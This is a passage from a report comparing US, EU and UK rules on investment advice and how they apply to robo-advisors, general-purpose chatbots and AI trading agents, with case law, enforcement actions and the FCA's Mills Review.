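| EU firm managing the portfolio | Yes | Yes, after a 10% fall and at each further 10% |
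| UK advisor | Depends on the service, but the firm must monitor outcomes across its clients | No general duty, but the firm must provide adequate support and avoid causing foreseeable harm |

In the United States, an adviser who charges a continuing fee has the most extensive duties. The SEC requires the adviser to give advice and monitor as often as is in the client's best interest, within the relationship they have agreed. They can agree on quarterly reviews, for example, with extra ones after big market events. The adviser has to disclose whether there will be extra reviews, because the SEC considers this a material fact. A client who wants a call during a crash can ask for one in the agreement.

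If a broker who has agreed to review an account quarterly does so on March 31 and says nothing, the SEC treats the silence as a recommendation to hold, and the broker needs a reasonable basis for it on that date. A broker who looks at an account without having agreed to monitor it doesn't take on this duty. FINRA's suitability rule covers only explicit advice to hold.

Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover trades that clients decide on for themselves, and a broker doesn't have to refuse an order that goes against its advice. If a client first asks whether to sell and the broker says yes, that is a new recommendation. The broker then has to consider the client's circumstances on that day, including whether the client needs the money or is only frightened.

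The continuing adviser may be accountable for more after the sale than before it. The client now has $7,000 in cash and may still be paying 1% a year, or $70, to have it managed. The duty to monitor that the SEC sets for advisers includes checking whether the account type is still in the client's best interest. The adviser should probably ask whether the client's goals have really changed and, if they haven't, suggest a plan for buying back. This conversation could help the client more than trying to stop the sale, because so much depends on when the client buys back.

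The EU has the most specific duty to warn, but it applies to firms that manage portfolios, not to those that only advise. A manager has to tell the client when the portfolio has lost 10% of its value since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. Each notice is due by the end of the business day on which the portfolio reaches that level. In this example, the client would get notices at $9,000, $8,000 and $7,000.

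These notices keep the client informed, but three pieces of bad news in quick succession could also encourage a panicked sale. During the crash of March 2020, the FCA let British firms, which were then under the same rule, stop after the first notice if they kept clients informed in other ways. Contact before a crash seems to work better, based on the study by Greig and colleagues. None of these rules requires an advisor to rehearse with a client what the client will do in a crash, though suitability assessments and yearly reviews are good opportunities to do so.

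An EU firm that gives one-off advice must tell the client in writing whether the investment is likely to need periodic reviews. If the client doesn't arrange any, the firm has no general duty to follow up. When the client decides on their own to sell an ordinary fund, the firm can usually carry out the order without assessing whether selling is suitable.

In the UK, the client would have no claim merely because a suitable investment fell and they sold it. But the Consumer Duty covers how the firm lets customers sell. Its rules call for "appropriate friction", meaning steps that give people a chance to understand a risky decision, and forbid unreasonable barriers. The firm could probably show a screen explaining that a client who sells will miss any recovery, but it probably couldn't make a determined client wait a week for a phone call.

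The British firm would also have to look for similar sales by other clients. If many people who ticked "comfortable with large losses" sold in the same crash, the firm would need to find out why. It might change the questionnaire, explain possible losses in pounds rather than percentages, or contact new investors before the next fall. If it changed nothing, a later client with the same questionnaire and the same loss would have a much stronger complaint.

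## How the rules apply to robo-advisors, chatbots and trading agents

A duty to give suitable advice protects a client only if somebody owes it. The company that runs a robo-advisor owes this duty to its clients. The British regulator thinks nobody owes it when the advice comes from a general-purpose chatbot, and American law is unsettled. Responsibility is even harder to assign for trading agents, because the customer, the brokerage and the company behind the model may all contribute to a trade.

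| Type of AI advisor | Who answers for the advice in the US | Who answers for it in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisor | The registered firm that runs it | The authorised firm that runs it |
| Human advisor who uses an LLM | The advisor's firm | The firm and its senior managers |
| General-purpose chatbot | Unsettled | Nobody, in the FCA's view |
| Chatbot built to give investment advice | Probably the company that offers it | Probably the company that offers it |
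| Customer's own agent, connected to a brokerage | Unsettled, and brokerages disclaim responsibility | Depends on what the agent does and who supplies it |
| Brokerage's own agent | Probably the brokerage, if the agent chooses the investments | Probably the brokerage, if the agent chooses the investments |

### Robo-advisors

An American robo-advisor registers as an investment adviser and owes its clients the same fiduciary duty as a firm with human advisers. SEC staff confirmed this in a guidance update in February 2017. Much of the update is about the client questionnaire, since a client may never speak to a person who could notice a strange answer. The staff suggested that firms check whether their questions are clear and collect enough information, and that the software flag contradictory answers. In tests by Bakshi and colleagues, a clarifying question of this kind also did the most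 to steady LLMs' advice.

The SEC has brought several cases against robo-advisors. In 2018 Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty because it had told clients that it would watch their accounts for "wash sales" and did not do so. In a wash sale, an investor sells at a loss and buys the same investment back so soon that the tax benefit disappears. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in Wealthfront's tax-saving programme.

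Betterment paid $9 million in 2023 over a similar programme. It had not told clients that it had started checking their accounts for tax savings every two days instead of daily, and coding errors stopped the programme from working for some of them. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 each on average.

In the largest case, three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab agreed in 2022 to pay $187 million. Their robo-advisor charged no advisory fee but kept part of every portfolio in cash. Schwab's bank lent this money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The firm told clients it had chosen the amount of cash by a disciplined method to seek the best returns. But its own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk.

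The SEC acted against these firms because what they did differed from what they had told clients, not because clients' portfolios did badly. Even in the Schwab case, where the SEC came closest to judging results, the key evidence was the firm's own forecast, so the test was still based on what the firm knew beforehand. A robo-advisor whose clients all sold in a crash could pass the same test if it had described its service honestly and asked clients sensible questions.

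### Firms that use an LLM behind the scenes

If a human advisor asks an LLM to draft a portfolio and sends it to a client, the advisor's firm is responsible for the recommendation. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, took this position in a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services. ESMA holds a firm's management responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers employees who use a public chatbot at work without their managers' knowledge.

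The FCA holds firms responsible for AI they buy from other companies, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that regulatory obligations also stay with the business and its senior managers when the AI acts on its own.

Firms commonly have a person review each draft. This catches an invented fund or a wrong tax rate, but it is much less likely to catch the faults that audits of LLMs have found. A reviewer who sees one draft can't tell that a slightly different answer about risk tolerance would have produced a very different portfolio. A firm has to run the model on many hypothetical clients to find that out.

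### When a chatbot's developer counts as an adviser

The Investment Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The SEC read these terms broadly in a 1987 release. Compensation can be any economic benefit, even if the client pays no separate fee for the advice. A chatbot subscription could count, and so could a commission the developer earns when a user opens an account. The advice doesn't have to name a security, so telling someone to hold shares rather than property may be enough.

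The developer's most obvious defence is the Act's exclusion for publishers. The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters after several criminal convictions had led the SEC to revoke his company's registration as an adviser. The Supreme Court ruled that he could continue, because the Act excludes genuine publications "of general and regular circulation". Every subscriber received the same commentary, and Lowe did not time the newsletters to particular market events. The Court noted that he did not have the personal relationship with readers that an adviser has with clients.

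A chatbot fits this exclusion badly. It writes a separate answer for each user, often based on that user's age, income and debts, and it answers whenever the user asks, including during a market crash. Three justices would have decided *Lowe* on free-speech grounds instead, but they too distinguished publishing from taking charge of a client's affairs and exercising judgement for them. When ChatGPT reads a user's balances and proposes a plan, it looks more like a personal adviser than a publisher. OpenAI could reply that it sells a general tool, like a spreadsheet, and that the user makes the decision. No American court appears to have ruled on the question.

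The SEC also hasn't settled whether AI tools can count as investment advice or need registration. Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, acknowledged this in February, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). He was still keen on the technology. MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026) reports that he imagined investors questioning a fund's AI agent instead of reading a 200-page document. He invited firms to propose pilot programmes or ask for "no-action relief", an assurance that SEC staff won't recommend enforcement against a particular plan.

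In the EU, MiFID II defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a transaction in a particular investment, including a recommendation to hold it. If a frightened client describes their finances to a chatbot, names their fund, and is told that someone in their position should keep it, that seems to fit the definition. But MiFID II's licensing rules apply to firms whose regular business is providing investment services, and a developer can argue that its business is software. ESMA and national regulators warned investors in March 2025 not to rely only on AI tools, but did not declare general-purpose chatbots to be investment firms. The AI Act adds little, since its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not investment advice.

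### The British boundary and the Mills Review

British law regulates advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment if someone gives it "by way of business", meaning continuously and commercially. "Sell that fund" could therefore be regulated, but "put 60% in shares" generally isn't, because it is generic advice that doesn't name a particular investment. The American definition is probably wider on this point.

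EconoTimes reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but thinks tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) that the regulator's conclusion about general-purpose AI deserves serious scrutiny. *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords also challenged the FCA over whether platforms such as ChatGPT should be regulated.

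The fullest official treatment is *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, and published in July. Mills concludes that the overall framework is sound but that general-purpose chatbots are putting pressure on the boundary of what it covers. A British bank can now get permission to offer "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for a group of customers with similar characteristics, but it needs a separate permission to give full personal advice. A chatbot company outside the rules has fewer duties, yet its chatbot can tailor an answer to one person's circumstances without either permission.

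Mills recommends that the FCA review within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027, how people use general-purpose chatbots for personal finance. The review would cover harm to consumers and the legal tests, including how "by way of business" applies to a tool that answers questions on any subject. If the FCA finds a gap, it could change its guidance or ask the Treasury, which sets the boundary of regulation, to move it. The Treasury can also bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring every company that does it to become fully authorised, which could suit chatbots fairly well.

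The FCA has responded cautiously. In October it said it was working six of the review's seven recommendations into its existing plans. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked developers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers but set no deadline, EconoTimes reports. Three days later another official, Sara Woodroffe, stressed that the FCA would not push for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Mills had recommended that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers in the long term.

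### Should the developer owe a duty?

People who ask a chatbot what to do with their savings get much the same service as an advisor's clients, and many think they have the same protection. In an FCA survey in July, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. The developer is also the only party that can correct the model for everyone. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, so a fault affecting one in a thousand of them would affect more than 200,000 people. Without a duty of loyalty, little in financial law would stop a developer from steering those users towards products that pay it a commission. Mills expects referral fees and paid placement to blur the boundary further.

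The main argument against a duty is that it might lead developers to make chatbots refuse to answer. Only about 9% of British adults receive traditional financial advice each year, so most people who lost the chatbot wouldn't replace it with an advisor. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, people who followed an LLM's advice saved more and diversified better than the survey respondents did. If the EU's rule against advising without enough information about the client were applied to a chatbot, someone who only wants to know whether selling in a crash is usually wise would face a long interview or a refusal.

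Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't see the conversations or correct copies that users already have. The developer therefore couldn't meet a duty to monitor advice, though a company that builds a financial service on the model could.

A duty seems easier to justify for specific features than for chatbots as a whole. If a company connects a chatbot to people's investment accounts, markets it for money decisions or earns commissions on what it recommends, the company has chosen to enter the advice business and can afford to test its advice. The FCA's distinction between general-purpose and purpose-built tools supports this approach, but it will be hard to apply to OpenAI's personal finance feature, which is a purpose-built part of a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI launched the feature only in the United States, so the FCA may not have had to decide how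 to classify it.

This approach would also reward companies for saying that their products don't give advice. Anthropic says it did not design Claude's personal finance feature to give investment advice, but users can still ask Claude about their investments. A regulator would have to look at what a product regularly does as well as how the company describes it.

### What a harmed user can do

A client of an authorised British firm can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but a ChatGPT user who loses money has no equivalent service. In a survey of 5,026 adults commissioned by the Mills Review, only 40% correctly identified that such a user has no formal route to recourse. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice. One participant in the review's focus groups asked, "Is there regulation or any back up? Or is it on you still?" Mills notes that general consumer law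 may sometimes provide redress, though its effectiveness for AI depends on the circumstances.

In the United States, even clients of registered advisers have limited rights under federal law. The Supreme Court decided in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that a client can sue under the Advisers Act to cancel an unlawful contract and recover what they paid, but not to get damages for a breach of fiduciary duty. Clients mostly rely on state law or arbitration instead.

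A chatbot user would probably have to sue for negligence or misrepresentation, and show that the developer owed them a duty and that the chatbot's advice caused the loss. The contract may limit what they can recover. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap would be $240. If a chatbot had told the client in the opening example to sell at $7,000, this would cover about a ninth of the $2,220 loss. Courts don't always enforce such caps, but few people would hire a lawyer to challenge one.

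The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses, so an investor can't use them to recover money lost by selling a fund at the wrong time.

### Trading agents

Whether anyone has given advice depends a great deal on the customer's instruction. Suppose a customer tells a trading agent to sell everything if the market falls by 10% in a week. The customer has made the decision, and the agent is carrying out a standing order. If the customer instead tells the same agent to "manage this $10,000 sensibly", the agent has to choose the investments, as a portfolio manager does.

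Seven House Democrats wrote to the SEC about AI trading agents on June 23, a few weeks after Robinhood began letting customers connect their own. Foster and Sherman (2026), the letter's lead signatories, noted that brokerages' disclosures disclaim any responsibility to supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and don't guarantee that an agent's actions will suit the customer. They asked thirteen questions, including whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's obligations and when an agent's developer must register, and requested answers by July 31. The blog elmerdata.ai later said the SEC had still not addressed the thirteen questions, though it had commented on AI agents in general.

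A disclaimer can't cancel an existing duty, because American securities law voids agreements to waive it. But a disclaimer can help a broker argue that it never made a recommendation, in which case Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply. This argument is fairly strong when customers bring their own agents. It is weaker for the ready-made agent that Robinhood introduced in September, because Robinhood built and offers the service, even though OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the model. The SEC stated in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account acts as an investment adviser. A broker whose agent freely chooses a customer's investments could therefore owe the full fiduciary duty.

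Foster and Sherman also urged the SEC to return to a rule it had proposed in 2023. The rule would have applied when brokers and advisers used predictive technology to interact with investors. If the technology put the firm's interests first, the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise that effect, not just disclose the conflict. An app that learned to send whichever notifications produced the most trades would have been an obvious target. Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, one of fourteen it dropped that month, and House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) criticised the decision to withdraw it.

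Britain's FCA went a little further in November, when it published its expectations for AI agents, summarised in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Some agents may need authorisation when they launch, and others may come under the rules as they gain new abilities. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that technology companies, as well as banks and brokers, could be regulated on this basis. A company could thus come under the rules when its agent carries out a sale but not when its chatbot recommends one.

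Copy-trading services automatically copy another investor's trades for their customers. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, treats this as portfolio management if the customers don't approve each trade. A company that offered an AI agent that traded without such approval would probably be managing a portfolio too. If so, EU rules would require it to notify the client of 10% losses.

Mills also recommends minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including a verifiable mandate that sets out what the agent may do and how the customer can revoke it. A client could use the mandate to record, in a calm year, what the agent should do in a crash. But Mills warns that one-off consent may not be enough for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, and that customers may lose money before they notice anything wrong.

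### What regulators ask firms to test and record

Regulators mostly ask whether an AI system works as intended. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff suggested that robo-advisors test their code before using it and periodically afterwards, and check that it performs as the firm has told clients. In a 2024 statement, ESMA called for tests of accuracy and fairness, including performance in extreme markets. It also asked firms to record how they use AI in their decisions, which data and algorithms they use, and what they change over time.

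The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2027, published in October, include whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties. *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026) describes a nine-question checklist from DeepVest, which sells AI tools to advisors. DeepVest based the checklist partly on the SEC's priorities, and its questions include whether a tool gives the same answer twice, whether it stays accurate for different types of client, and whether it keeps a complete audit trail. A firm could answer all nine well without knowing whether any client had followed the advice. None of the thirteen questions from Congress is about how customers who use trading agents have fared, either.

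British rules come closest to measuring clients' results, because the Consumer Duty already requires firms to monitor outcomes. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) applies this to AI through examples of good and poor practice. The examples address testing results across different groups of customers, EconoTimes reports, but add no new requirements. Mills wants testing to continue after a system is in use and expects outcomes to become harder to demonstrate as agents take over more decisions. A firm can still choose measures, such as complaints or customer satisfaction, that would not show that a client sold in a panic.

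The Duty also doesn't apply to companies outside the FCA's remit. A British bank has to check how customers fare after using its chatbot, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't, even if many more people ask that chatbot for advice. If the FCA carries out the review that Mills recommends, it could ask developers that can see users' accounts for the missing evidence on how many people who asked about selling in a falling market then sold, and how long they took to buy back.
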